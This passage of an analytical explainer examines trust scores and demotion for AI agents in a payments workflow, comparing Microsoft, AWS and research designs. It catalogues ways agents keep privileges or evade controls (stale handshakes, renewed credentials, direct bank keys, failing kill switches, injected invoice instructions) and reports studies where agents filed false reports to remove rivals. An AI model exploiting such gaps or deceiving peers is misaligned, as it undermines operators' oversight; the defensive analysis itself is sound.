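The specification doesn't require an agent to check another's score before accepting a message. When the payments agent's bridge revokes its trust in the invoice agent, it sets the stored score to zero and marks the record as unverified. This immediately blocks the invoice agent's tool calls to the payments agent, but it doesn't delete the saved handshake.

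A saved handshake result could undo the revocation. Suppose the invoice agent passes a handshake at 10:00, the bridge revokes trust in it at 10:05, and the payments agent wants to send it a receipt at 10:06. Because the bridge no longer trusts the invoice agent, the software has to start a handshake before sending the message. The handshake returns the successful result from 10:00. If the software uses the bridge's ordinary verification routine, it then writes a new record with the old score of 800, and the invoice agent can call the payments agent's tools again. A programmer could prevent this by deleting the saved result on revocation, which the specification permits, but software that follows only the listed steps would have this fault.

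Other parts of AgentMesh handle revocation better. The software checks any configured revocation list every time it verifies an agent card, even if it has saved an earlier result. Credentials, the short-lived tokens that show what an agent may do, can be withdrawn faster than trust. Microsoft says a credential's revocation spreads within five seconds. A payments agent that validated the invoice agent's credential on every request could therefore stop a revoked agent long before the saved handshake expired.

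The payments agent can also require a new handshake before each payment instead of using saved results. Microsoft's target for a handshake is 200 milliseconds, a small delay for a payment. The score may still be slightly out of date, because the tutorial's risk scorer recalculates scores only every 30 seconds.

#### Agents that no longer exist

A saved result can also remain after the agent has stopped working. Microsoft's *ADR 0005* (2026), a design note from April, describes "ghost agents", which have crashed, lost their credentials or gone out of service but still appear to other agents as verified, with high scores. The note proposes that every agent send a signal, by default at least once every 300 seconds. If the signal stops, the agent can't use its authority, however high its score.

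This proposal would stop the payments agent from relying on a peer that has crashed. It would do little about a late demotion, because a demoted agent is still running and can keep sending the signal.

#### Keys in the same memory as the records

The trust bridge protects each stored record with an HMAC, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. If a fault changes a score in memory, the checksum no longer matches, so the bridge deletes the record and refuses the peer.

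The key is in the same process memory as the scores, though, so an attacker who can change a score there can also compute a matching checksum. Microsoft acknowledges this and says the check guards only against accidents. It advises operators who worry about attackers to move the key and checksums to a separate process, secure hardware or a remote signing service. Without that, anyone who gains write access to the payments agent's memory can make it trust any agent they like.

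### Scores from other organisations

An AgentMesh handshake works only if the receiver has access to a registry that lists the sender. A supplier's agent may not be listed in one, because it may belong to a firm with its own platform and scorer. For this case, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) puts the score in an identity document that the scorer signs. The specification is an individual draft, with its latest revision dated 30 October, and is one of a family of proposals for AGTP, a protocol between agents.

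Hood uses "tier" for the strength of an agent's identity check, not for a band of scores. A Tier 1 agent's identity is based on proof that the registrant controls an internet domain, on an entry in a tamper-evident log, or on proof of both a domain and a blockchain address. A Tier 2 agent's identity is based only on an organisation's statement that the agent belongs to it. Tier 3 is for testing.

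The trust score is separate from the tier and runs from 0 to 1, and new agents score between 0.40 and 0.60. A Tier 1 agent that behaves badly may score 0.30, while a Tier 2 agent may score 0.85. The Tier 2 agent still couldn't order a payment, because the draft limits it to querying documents and knowledge unless it has an additional certificate.

Before the payments agent uses a score from such a document, it must make four checks:

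- The scorer's signature is valid.
- The score lies between 0 and 1.
- The document gives the time at which the scorer computed the score, and that time is recent enough for the action.
- The payments agent recognises the scorer.

The signature covers both the score and its timestamp, so the invoice agent's owner can't put a new date on an old, better score. In the latest revision, a score without a timestamp is treated as missing, but the rest of the identity document remains valid.

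#### How fresh is fresh enough?

Hood recommends a maximum age for each kind of action:

| Action | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing data or making other outside changes | 5 minutes |
| Handing elevated authority to another agent | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

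Matching the limit to the possible damage makes more sense than a single 15-minute limit for everything. These limits are recommendations, though, and the 30-second limit for purchases doesn't fit the draft's advice to scorers. Hood recommends that scorers refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. A score refreshed every five minutes is under 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, so if requests arrived at random moments, a payments agent that applied the limit would have to turn away nine out of ten. The scorer would need to refresh scores about ten times as often as Hood recommends, or the payments agent would have to accept older scores.

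#### Several scorers, several formulas

Hood expects many scorers to compete, much as credit bureaus do, and leaves the formula to each of them, so two scorers may legitimately give the same agent different scores. Suppose the payments agent requires 0.70 and accepts two scorers, and one gives a supplier's agent 0.78 while the other gives it 0.55. The supplier will present the 0.78. The draft leaves a method for combining scores from several scorers to future work, so for now the payments agent's operator has to decide which scorer to believe.

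A cut-off chosen for one scorer may be much too strict or too lenient for another. Hood recommends, but doesn't require, that scorers publish their formulas and weights, which would help an operator set a separate cut-off for each scorer.

Another individual draft, *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (2026), instead specifies how to calculate the score from records that both parties to an interaction keep. The receiver multiplies measures of how well connected an agent is, whether its chain of records is intact and how varied its interactions are. Two receivers with the same records and settings should get the same score, but receivers may hold different records, and the draft offers two methods for measuring connections.

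### A valid signature on a bad message

A scorer's signature proves that the scorer issued this score for this agent at this time, but not that the score is right. If the scorer missed a year of forged invoices, its signature on the resulting 0.95 is still valid. Hood concedes that an attacker who takes over a scorer can issue any score for any agent in its charge, and that the protocol can't prevent this. The draft suggests that receivers compare scores from several independent scorers, and that scorers record the scores they issue in a log that others can inspect. Comparing scores helps only if the scorers don't all depend on the same faulty evidence.

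Even a correct score is weak evidence that a particular message is safe to accept. If the invoice agent acts on the hidden text in the forged invoice and asks the payments agent to pay the thief, the request passes all eight of AgentMesh's checks.

AgentMesh forbids inherited trust, so the payments agent must not trust a third agent merely because the invoice agent does. But this rule covers only trust in agents, so it doesn't block the thief's instruction, which arrives inside a message from an agent that the payments agent has verified. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this gap among the remaining risks. The toolkit governs the tools that agents call, but not the documents and other context that they take in and pass on.

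The toolkit inspects content separately from the score. Microsoft's guide describes a scanner that looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, and a gateway that looks for suspicious patterns in tool calls, such as payment card numbers or dangerous system commands. A thief's bank account number would pass both if it were correctly formatted. The guide lists the confused deputy as a threat but has no built-in detection for it, and tells operators to use the policy engine or write their own rules. The wholesaler could write a rule that compares each account number with the one on file for the supplier and holds the payment if they differ. That rule would catch the forged invoice. If the wholesaler only raised the score threshold from 700 to 900, the thief could still get the invoice through by waiting for an agent with a high enough score.

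## What does an agent lose when its score falls?

Most designs assign an agent a level based on its score and restrict actions that require a higher level. They differ in how much an agent loses with each step down and in whether the level check runs where the agent can't interfere with it.

### Microsoft's four rings

Microsoft's draft specification *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (May 2026) assigns each agent to one of four rings according to an "effective score" between 0 and 1.

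| Ring | What it takes to get in | Actions it permits | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Closed to agents; a human witness must approve each operation | Changing the system's configuration, imposing penalties | Everything |
| 1, Privileged | Score above 0.95, plus consensus | Changes that nobody can undo | Full network and files, 16 tools at once |
| 2, Standard | Score above 0.60 | Changes that somebody can undo, at least partly | Approved network addresses, assigned folders, 8 tools at once |
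| 3, Sandbox | Any score | Reading | No network, no files, 2 tools at once |

A high score alone takes an agent no further than Ring 2. Even an agent with a perfect 1.0 needs consensus to enter Ring 1, though the specification treats consensus as a yes-or-no input and doesn't define who has to agree. The witness for Ring 0 is a site reliability engineer, someone responsible for keeping the service running, who approves the operation through a separate channel.

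The ring required for an action depends on how a programmer labels the action. The wholesaler would probably label a bank transfer irreversible, which puts it in Ring 1. If the programmer instead reasons that an honest supplier would refund a mistaken payment and labels the transfer partly reversible, an agent with a score of 0.61 can send money. The labels also don't reflect how sensitive the data is, so reading every supplier's bank details is a Ring 3 action, just like reading a price list.

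Suppose the invoice agent starts in Ring 1 with a score of 0.97. It reads mail, looks up orders, marks invoices as matched and pays small bills. When its score falls to 0.95, it drops to Ring 2 and can no longer pay bills. It probably can't send email either, since nobody can unsend a message, but it can still save a draft and mark invoices as matched. Nothing more changes until the score reaches 0.60, so an agent at 0.61 has the same permissions as one at 0.94.

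At 0.60 the agent drops to Ring 3 and can no longer mark invoices. It's unclear whether it can still read its mail, because Ring 3 allows reading but not network access. Agents in every ring may call tools, so reading should work if the mail tool runs on a separate server with its own connection, but it will fail if the agent's own process has to contact the mail server.

The default settings could shut the agent out altogether. Agents work in sessions, which last up to an hour by default, and Microsoft's guide to the software, *Agent Hypervisor*, lists 0.60 as the default minimum score for joining one. An agent that falls to 0.55 could keep reading until its session ends, but it couldn't join the next one. An operator who wants demoted agents to keep doing harmless work has to lower that minimum.

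Demotion isn't automatic under the specification either. Microsoft says software "should" demote an agent whose score no longer supports its ring, and in technical standards "should" means a recommendation. The access check compares rings, not scores, so a lower score has no effect until some component recalculates the ring.

#### Borrowed rings

An agent can also borrow a higher ring, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. Borrowing a ring requires a lower score than holding it permanently. An agent needs 0.50 to borrow Ring 2, and 0.85 plus a sponsor's statement to borrow Ring 1. An agent demoted to Ring 3 at 0.55 could therefore ask to borrow Ring 2 immediately.

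An agent can keep a borrowed ring after losing the score that justified the loan, because the software uses that ring until the loan expires or someone revokes it. If the invoice agent's score collapsed ten minutes into a one-hour loan of Ring 1, the agent could keep making payments for the other 50 minutes. This can't happen in the public preview, which refuses every request to borrow a ring.

Sponsorship is another way around the threshold. In an example from the guide, an agent with a score of 0.45 gets into Ring 2 because an agent with a score of 0.92 vouches for it. Both agents are penalised if the sponsored agent misbehaves, but until then the low score doesn't restrict it.

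### AWS's four tiers

AWS divides its 100-point scale as follows.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people review afterward |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Read and write; a person approves high-risk operations |
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible |

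Falling from Autonomous to Trusted changes little for the invoice agent, which can still pay, though a person may review anything unusual. At 70 it becomes Supervised, and each payment waits for approval while the agent continues its other work. At 40 it can only read and list. If its two visible tools are the mailbox and the order database, it can find the order that matches an invoice but can't record the match.

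The approval stage makes this loss of privileges more gradual than Microsoft's. Payments slow before they stop, and the wholesaler can keep using an agent whose judgement it has begun to doubt. Approvals take staff time, which grows with the number of demoted agents.

AWS writes its restrictions in Cedar, a language for access rules in which one "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. A forbid rule blocks all write, execute and delete actions at Probation. Promotion removes the rule and demotion restores it. While the rule is in place, the agent can't send money even if it still has a permission to do so from last year's busy season. AWS describes this mechanism only for Probation and doesn't explain how the gateway holds a payment for approval at Supervised.

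The gateway runs outside the agent's process and reads the current tier on every call, so a demotion takes effect on the next call. AWS also runs faster checks inside the agent's process, such as a search for known injection phrases. AWS is right not to rely on these alone, since anyone who took over the process could turn them off.

### Taking away one capability at a time

Both schemes move the whole agent down a level. Microsoft's calibration guide instead suggests a separate threshold for each capability. Its conservative set of thresholds, which it recommends for regulated industries, requires a score of 300 out of 1,000 to read data, 600 to write data and 700 to send email. AgentCap also withdraws capabilities in steps.

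The guide has no threshold for payments, so suppose the wholesaler sets one at 900. As the invoice agent's score falls, it loses its payment privileges first, then email, then writing and finally reading. Each loss is small, and the agent stays useful for longer than in the ring scheme, where a fall to 0.60 takes away writing, files and network access together.

Separate thresholds still don't match the penalty to the fault. If the invoice agent has been overwriting orders and its score falls from 720 to 690, it loses email access but can still overwrite orders. The deny list in Microsoft's draft on trust and coordination is a more direct remedy. An operator can add a single capability to the list, and the entry overrides any grant, so the wholesaler could block writes to the order database without changing the agent's other privileges.

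Rings are easier to test because there are only four sets of permissions. A deny list covering six capabilities allows 64 combinations, and some are more dangerous than they look. For example, an agent that has lost the right to pay but can still read bank details and send email can leak those details to a thief. A deny list works well for a specific, well-understood fault. If the agent has acted on hidden instructions, the operator has reason to doubt everything it does, and moving it to a more restricted ring is safer.

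### One score, several meanings

A threshold only works if every component uses the same one, and Microsoft's documents set the boundaries in different places. The identity specification and the monitoring tutorial define the tiers differently. Microsoft's tutorial *Trust and Identity* puts agents in Ring 0 at 900, Ring 1 at 700 and Ring 2 at 500, and these rings differ from those in the Execution Control draft. The table is based on the assumption that the effective score is the score divided by 1,000, although Microsoft says it also reflects "environmental factors".

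| Score | Tier, identity specification | Tier, monitoring tutorial | Ring, Execution Control | Ring, identity tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 | Verified partner | Verified partner | 2 | 0 |
| 750 | Trusted | Trusted | 2 | 1 |
| 550 | Standard | Standard | 3 | 2 |
| 450 | Probationary | Standard | 3 | 3 |
| 250 | Untrusted | Probationary | 3 | 3 |

The calibration guide tells operators to make an agent read-only when it falls out of the standard tier. At a score of 450, the invoice agent would therefore lose write access in a component that follows the specification but keep it in one that follows Microsoft's monitoring tutorial. The disagreement over rings is more serious because, at 920, one document bars the agent from irreversible actions, while the other gives it full access without requiring consensus or a human witness.

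Some documents also contradict themselves:

- In the identity specification, Microsoft classes 450 as probationary but labels the same score "standard" in the result of a handshake. It says that this is intentional because the agent has already passed cryptographic verification. That is a weak reason, since verification is no evidence of how the agent has behaved.
- The same specification suggests allowing actions at 500 and above and issuing warnings below 400, which leaves no rule for 450.
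- The calibration guide's permissive settings allow email from 400, but its instructions for demotion make every agent below 500 read-only.

AWS's tiers have a smaller gap of this kind. They end at whole numbers, but a weighted average can come to 70.4, which is in neither Supervised nor Trusted.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft has corrected its documents. The monitoring tutorial's age doesn't fully explain the mismatch. The tutorial was online by April 2026, before the identity specification's date of 17 May, but the coordination draft, dated July 2025, already starts the standard tier at 500. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Changelog* contained only the notice "Documentation coming soon".

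An operator can avoid the problem by storing the boundaries in one place that every component reads from. The coordination draft also requires tests at scores on either side of each boundary, including 299, 300, 499 and 500. A component built with the tutorial's boundaries would fail at 299 and 499, so it's worth running these tests before turning on automatic demotion.

### Half-finished tasks

Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill in three steps. It reserves the amount in the budget, sends the money and marks the invoice as paid. If a demotion takes away its write access after the second step, the agent can't mark the invoice as paid. The invoice will still look unpaid, so whoever takes over may pay it again.

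Microsoft's Execution Control draft has procedures for failed steps and agent shutdowns, but it applies neither to demotion. When a step in a task fails, the software retries it and then undoes the completed steps in reverse order. When an operator shuts an agent down, the software tries to hand its unfinished steps to a substitute.

Undoing the steps here would make the records even less accurate, because the software could release the reserved budget but couldn't recall the money. If the undo ran with the agent's own permissions, the agent's new ring might block the undo as well. Handing the last step to a person or another agent is better. The wholesaler could also build a payment tool that sends the money and marks the invoice in a single call, so that a demotion can't happen between the two steps.

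When an agent's safety score falls below its minimum, AWS replaces the agent with its last stable version. AWS doesn't explain what happens to the tasks that the replaced version had open. It also records the state before each action, which helps staff restore a database entry but doesn't reverse a payment.

### Credentials issued before the demotion

A demoted agent may still hold credentials issued when its score was higher. In Microsoft's toolkit, credentials last 15 minutes by default, and their validity depends on their status and expiry time, not the agent's score. The toolkit revokes them automatically only when the score falls below 300, so an invoice agent that drops from 750 to 450 would keep a valid credential for payments.

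A demoted agent might keep its old permissions for much longer than 15 minutes. Shortly before a credential expires, the software replaces it with a new one that has the same capabilities, and the renewal steps in the identity specification don't include checking the score. Unless the operator adds that check, the agent could keep renewing its old permissions indefinitely. The toolkit has a function that revokes all of an agent's credentials at once, so an operator can call it at every demotion and then issue a narrower credential.

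Other agents may also hold outdated records. At each handshake, they save the invoice agent's score and a list of its capabilities, and withdrawing a capability in the central registry doesn't necessarily update the saved list.

### Agents it has delegated work to

Before its demotion, the invoice agent may have handed part of its work to a helper agent. Microsoft requires the helper's capabilities to be a subset of the invoice agent's, and the helper's ring can't be more powerful than the invoice agent's.

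These limits apply when the invoice agent delegates the work. The specifications list no step that demotes the helper if the invoice agent is demoted later. The registry can verify a chain of delegation by checking that every agent in it is active. A suspended or revoked agent would fail this check, but a demoted one is still active, so its helper passes. The coordination draft has an emergency command that revokes every capability a compromised agent has granted. An operator could use it after a demotion, though it would stop harmless helpers too.

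AWS gives each delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. This prevents a confused deputy problem, in which a demoted agent uses the privileges of a more trusted one. If a Supervised invoice agent asks an Autonomous payments agent to make a payment, a person must approve it. The payments agent keeps its own tier for other work.

The rule becomes more restrictive as chains get longer. If each of five agents has an independent 10 percent chance of being below Autonomous, about 41 percent of the actions that pass through all five will lose their autonomy. A firm that splits its work among many small agents will need more human approvals than one that uses a few large ones.

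The software also has to detect the chain. If the invoice agent adds a line to a shared spreadsheet and the payments agent later pays everything on the sheet, the gateway may receive only a request from an Autonomous agent.

### Other routes to the same tool

A restriction works only if every route to the tool passes through the check. If the invoice agent's configuration includes a key to the bank's interface, and its process can reach the internet, the agent can make payments while on Probation without AWS's gateway registering a call. The wholesaler should give the bank key only to the gateway and block the agent's direct connection to the bank.

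Microsoft's Ring 3 blocks the agent from using the network, accessing files and starting other programs. Ring 2 is less strict and limits the agent to a list of approved network addresses. However, an empty list allows every address, so an operator who forgets to fill it in gives the agent access to the whole internet. Similarly, a credential that lists no resources is valid for all of them.

A failed check can also let an agent keep privileges it should have lost. Microsoft's identity specification requires trust operations to refuse access when something goes wrong, but if the software can't look up a score, it uses the default of 500. An agent at 250, which should have lost its credentials, would be treated as a standard agent until the lookup worked again.

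Even measures stronger than demotion may not stop an agent. Microsoft acknowledges that the hypervisor's reference code records a quarantine but doesn't enforce it. The hypervisor's kill switch works only if the operator has registered a shutdown routine in advance. Otherwise, the software records that it failed to terminate the agent but still removes it from the kill switch's list, and the agent keeps running. AWS's emergency stop works independently of the agent's process by adding a rule at the gateway that forbids every tool call, typically within seconds. But an agent with its own bank credentials could still make payments without going through the gateway.

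## How quickly should a score fall, and how often is a sound agent demoted?

A score that falls fast takes privileges away from a bad agent early, but it also takes them from more agents that did nothing wrong. *AgentCap*, a preprint from November 2026, describes its scoring rule precisely enough for us to calculate both effects. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a new agent starts at 0.8. The software updates the score *t* after each outcome:

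- after a normal outcome, new score = *t* + 0.01 × (1 − *t*)
- after an anomaly, new score = 0.7 × *t*

A normal outcome closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30 percent of the score. Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses write access after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below 0.3, so the software revokes all its capabilities and isolates it.

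An agent can lose some privileges sooner. The preprint's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Agents start at 0.8, so a new invoice agent would lose the ability to send money after a single anomaly.

### What the 23 settings tested

The preprint also reports a sweep that changed one setting at a time and counted the anomalies it took to isolate an agent.

| Setting | Values tested | Anomalies before isolation |
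|---|---|---|
| Share of the score lost per anomaly | From 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 | 10 at the lowest value, then 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 |
| Share of the gap regained per normal outcome | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 in every case |
| Threshold for losing some capabilities | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 in every case |
| Threshold for isolation | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

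Each trial included one legitimate request, and the software authorized all 23. This shows that none of the settings blocks ordinary work outright, but it doesn't measure how often a sound agent loses privileges over months of use. Even if the 23 requests were a random sample of real work, which they weren't, zero refusals would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 12 percent. In a similar test, the policy in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) blocked all six plainly prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but the paper warns that results on hand-picked actions don't give a false-positive rate.

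The recovery rate made no difference in the sweep, presumably because no normal outcomes came between the anomalies. In long use, the recovery rate matters as much as the penalty.

### A sound agent over months of work

Suppose the software wrongly flags a share *p* of a sound agent's outcomes. On average, an outcome then adds 0.01 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*) to the score and removes 0.3 × *p* × *t*. The two balance when

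average score = 0.01(1 − *p*) / (0.01(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*)

This formula does not include the thresholds. To estimate how long the agent lasts before its score first drops below 0.3, we also have to assume that false alarms occur independently. Neither calculation appears in the preprint.

| Outcomes wrongly flagged | Average score | Outcomes before isolation, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | about 9,000 |
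| 2% | 0.62 | about 900 |
| 5% | 0.39 | about 110 |

If the invoice agent produces a hundred outcomes a day, it lasts about three months at 1 percent, nine days at 2 percent and little more than a day at 5 percent. Even at 1 percent, it would be able to send money a little less than half the time, because the sample policy requires a score of 0.8 or more.

The scores are this low because an anomaly removes 30 percent of the score, while a normal outcome restores only 1 percent of the gap to a full score. In the long-run average, one anomaly counts as much as 30 normal outcomes. With the failure weight of 3 that Nipu and colleagues used in their trial runs, an agent with 2 percent false alarms would average 0.94. The recovery rates in AgentCap's sweep correspond to failure weights from 6 to 60. They would give the same agent average scores from 0.89 down to 0.45, although the sweep showed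 no difference between the rates.

#### How high is the false-alarm rate likely to be?

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms in small classifiers that screen tool outputs for hidden instructions, one kind of detector that could feed such a score. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of agent tasks, without any attack, and ran 15 detectors on the results. Individual detectors flagged anywhere from zero to more than 90 percent of these harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, classified "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. It flagged 29.5 percent of the outputs in the first collection, enough to interrupt 60 percent of the tasks there.

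Other detectors raised far fewer false alarms. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9 percent of the outputs in the first collection and none in the second, while Horizon-Labs flagged none in the first and 0.7 percent in the second. But a detector that flags none of the 339 outputs in the first collection could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.9 percent. If every false alarm counted as an anomaly under AgentCap's rule, that rate would put a sound agent's average score at 0.79, just below the score the sample policy requires for payments.

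Figures from a product in use are lower. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose users had to approve so many actions that they stopped paying close attention. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a classifier. According to Backslash Security, Anthropic's data show that the classifier blocks 0.4 percent of legitimate work and misses 17 percent of actions that go beyond what the user intended. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, AgentCap's rule would give an average of 0.89.

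According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the agent stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If 0.4 percent of a sound agent's actions were blocked, it would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. Auto mode doesn't convert these blocks into a trust score.

#### False alarms that come in clusters

The independence assumption makes the scoring rule look better than it is. A detector that flags one harmless confirmation will probably flag the next one too, so an agent whose job produces many of them may collect three anomalies within minutes. Under AgentCap's rule, such clusters leave an agent with a lower score than the same anomalies spread out. A new agent's score is 0.39 after two anomalies in a row, but 0.51 if 50 normal outcomes come between them. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in how agents treat one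 another. Teammates kept checking a partner's work for much longer after two failures in quick succession than after two failures further apart.

AgentCap can also cause a cluster of anomalies itself, because it counts every refused request as an anomaly, even when it refused the request because the agent's score was too low. Suppose one false alarm lowers the invoice agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The agent tries to pay the next bill, and AgentCap refuses because payments require a score of 0.8. That refusal lowers the score to 0.392. If the agent tries again, its score drops to 0.274, and AgentCap isolates the agent.

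The software returns the reason for each refusal, so a well-designed agent might stop trying. Not counting refusals caused by a low score would still be safer, since they are not evidence of new misconduct.

### Harm before demotion, work lost to false demotion

A gentler penalty would let both sound and bad agents keep their privileges for longer. Suppose an invoice agent starts paying forged invoices of €4,800 each, and the software flags every fourth one and counts the others as normal. The agent can keep paying until the software isolates it. Under the default rule, that would happen after 12 payments, or about €58,000. If each anomaly cut the score by only 10 percent, it would happen after 56 payments, or about €269,000. But the gentler penalty would also raise the average score of a sound agent with 2 percent false alarms from 0.62 to 0.83.

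*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for a memory that several agents share, is much gentler. An agent starts at 1.0 and loses 0.03 when the software flags something it wrote, though each signal has less effect as the agent's record grows. Below 0.3 it can no longer write or delete, which takes a new agent 27 flagged entries in a row. An agent at 1.0 with 1,000 earlier signals could submit almost 290 flagged entries before losing write access. This protects a sound agent very well, but it lets a faulty one leave a lot of bad data for other agents to read.

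The usual argument for steep falls is that missing a dangerous agent does more harm than temporarily restricting a safe one. Zagarella (2026) uses this argument in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, to support a rule that tightens requirements by one level after a single failed check and relaxes them only after sustained success. A false alarm does modest harm under that rule. An agent that used to act alone might have to get a person to confirm its drafts, and only for the class of action that failed. The argument is weaker for AgentCap, where three anomalies stop all the agent's work. Zagarella also warns that relaxing requirements too slowly makes recovery from a false failure disproportionately long.

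An agent can also lose by being too suspicious. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents*, agents had to pay to check their partners' work, and the agent that never came to trust its partners lost every scenario with an unreliable partner. The penalty for indecision, rather than misplaced trust, caused 99 percent of its losses.

A better detector lets a system demote bad agents sooner and demote fewer sound ones, whereas changing the penalty or the detector's alarm threshold improves one only by worsening the other. When Liu set PIGuard's threshold to flag only 1 percent of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught just 2 percent of the attacks in the first collection. Horizon-Labs caught 82 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

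### When one event should be enough

It makes little sense to wait for two more anomalies if an agent tries to send the whole customer database to an unknown address. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against agents that behave well until something triggers them, lets a single malicious act collapse the trust score if the software detects it with high confidence. AWS recommends a response separate from the score, in which an anomaly above a set severity directly starts a containment routine while staff compare it with alerts from other detectors. The AWS approach is easier to undo because the agent keeps its earlier score after containment ends.

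Whether to isolate an agent after one alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. If isolating a sound agent loses work worth *C*, and isolating a compromised one prevents a loss of *H*, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of a compromise is above *C*/(*C* + *H*).

For example, if isolating the invoice agent costs €200 and the next forged payment would cost €4,800, the break-even probability is about 4 percent. Suppose one outcome in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 80 percent of attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, less than 1 percent of alarms are real, so isolation costs more than it saves. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 7 percent of alarms are real, so isolation saves more than it costs. Holding the payment for a person to check might cost only €5, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.1 percent and makes the hold worthwhile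 in both cases.

The software should therefore demote an agent after a single event, without waiting for its score to fall, when that kind of event is rarely a false alarm and the agent's next action could do lasting damage. When the alarm is less reliable, the software can hold the suspicious action and leave the agent's other privileges unchanged.

A MuleSoft product quarantines an agent only after a person reviews the case, and staff can reverse a mistaken quarantine in seconds. This avoids most false demotions, but a compromised agent can keep operating until someone reviews the alert.

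#### The toolkit's separate triggers

Any of the three limits in Microsoft's behaviour monitor can put a sound agent in quarantine, which lasts 15 minutes by default:

- **More than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds.** An invoice agent that is clearing a month-end backlog could exceed this even if every call succeeds.
- **Twenty failures in a row.** One success resets the count, so an agent with a moderate error rate is unlikely to reach 20. But if the order database goes offline, an agent that keeps retrying will. In Microsoft's own example, the tool that fails is called "flaky_api", yet the monitor quarantines the agent.
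- **Ten denied requests in total.** Successes don't reset this count. An agent that runs into one mistaken denial per 1,000 calls will reach the limit after about 10,000 calls, however good its record is otherwise.

The tutorial doesn't specify whether release from quarantine resets the count of denials. If release doesn't reset it, an agent with ten denials could return to quarantine at its next denial.

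An operator who connects the monitor to the score has to avoid counting one incident many times. One of Microsoft's code samples records a policy violation after any tool call if the agent is then in quarantine, so an agent that keeps calling tools during the 15-minute quarantine collects a new violation each time. If each violation lowers only the policy compliance part of the score, 16 of them would take a new agent from 500 to below 400, out of the tutorial's "standard" tier. Recording only one violation per quarantine would solve this.

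### False complaints

If a score depends on reports from other agents, a competitor can lower it by lying. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. In each, half the agents followed the rules and half were prone to break them. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report permanently removed an agent.

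In the marketing and chatbot simulations, this removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The bad agents there were language models that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. Nobody had trained them to file false reports, but they used reports to remove rivals. The same models mostly reported honestly in the fishing simulation, where stopping a rival that overfished also protected their own catch. But when the researchers instead used models told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fleet within three rounds.

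Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies:

- A small language model checked each report before the software acted on it. This improved results in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, but it didn't deter false reports because a liar could simply try again.
- The software removed any agent whose report failed the check. This worked very well against constant liars, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one chatbot setting, the results were worse than removing agents at random.
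- The software gave each reporter a reliability score and reduced it more for each successive false report. This was the best or second-best method in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Under the last method, with a penalty factor of 3, a reporter's weight falls to half a newcomer's after one false report, a quarter after two and a seventh after three. The software checks a report only when the complaints against an agent have enough combined weight, so a reporter that keeps filing false reports eventually can't trigger a check alone. An honest reporter that makes one mistake loses influence but keeps its other privileges.

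These simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and a discredited reporter couldn't come back under a new name. In an open network it could, and its reports would then get full weight, like any newcomer's. An operator could give newcomers' reports less weight, but would then ignore some honest complaints.

#### Many reports from one source

Several complaints may also come from a single source. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it that a certain person had committed a serious act. The agent agreed to ban the person, emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on a social network for agents. The target was a human, but the same method could discredit an agent. If the recipients had passed the claim on as their own complaints, a scorer that only counted complaints would have treated one lie as many independent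 reports.

The scorer can reduce this risk by grouping complaints by owner or by the evidence they cite, and capping how far each group can lower a score. *MiniRep* (2026), a system for weighing agents' opinions in a debate, limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same language model. This makes sense for complaints too, because ten copies of one model may all misread an invoice in the same way.

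In Hu and colleagues' design, agents must sign records of their prompts, tool calls and results, and disputes are checked against those records before a penalty is imposed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature can't guarantee that a record is true. But it establishes who submitted the record, so the scorer can penalise a reporter who lied. However, the design can also restrict an agent before any such check, when a forecasting model estimates its risk of misbehaviour at above 0.7. A false forecast would keep a sound agent out of new tasks while it waited for the arbitration that might clear it.

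A false complaint can also hurt agents that nobody complained about. Microsoft's network scoring passes part of an agent's penalty on to its recent partners. In the tutorial's example, one agent loses 50 points for a violation and its neighbour loses 7.5. A payments agent that deals with every other agent would lose points for each false complaint against any of them. Scorers should confirm a complaint before passing on any of the penalty.

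### Provoked denials

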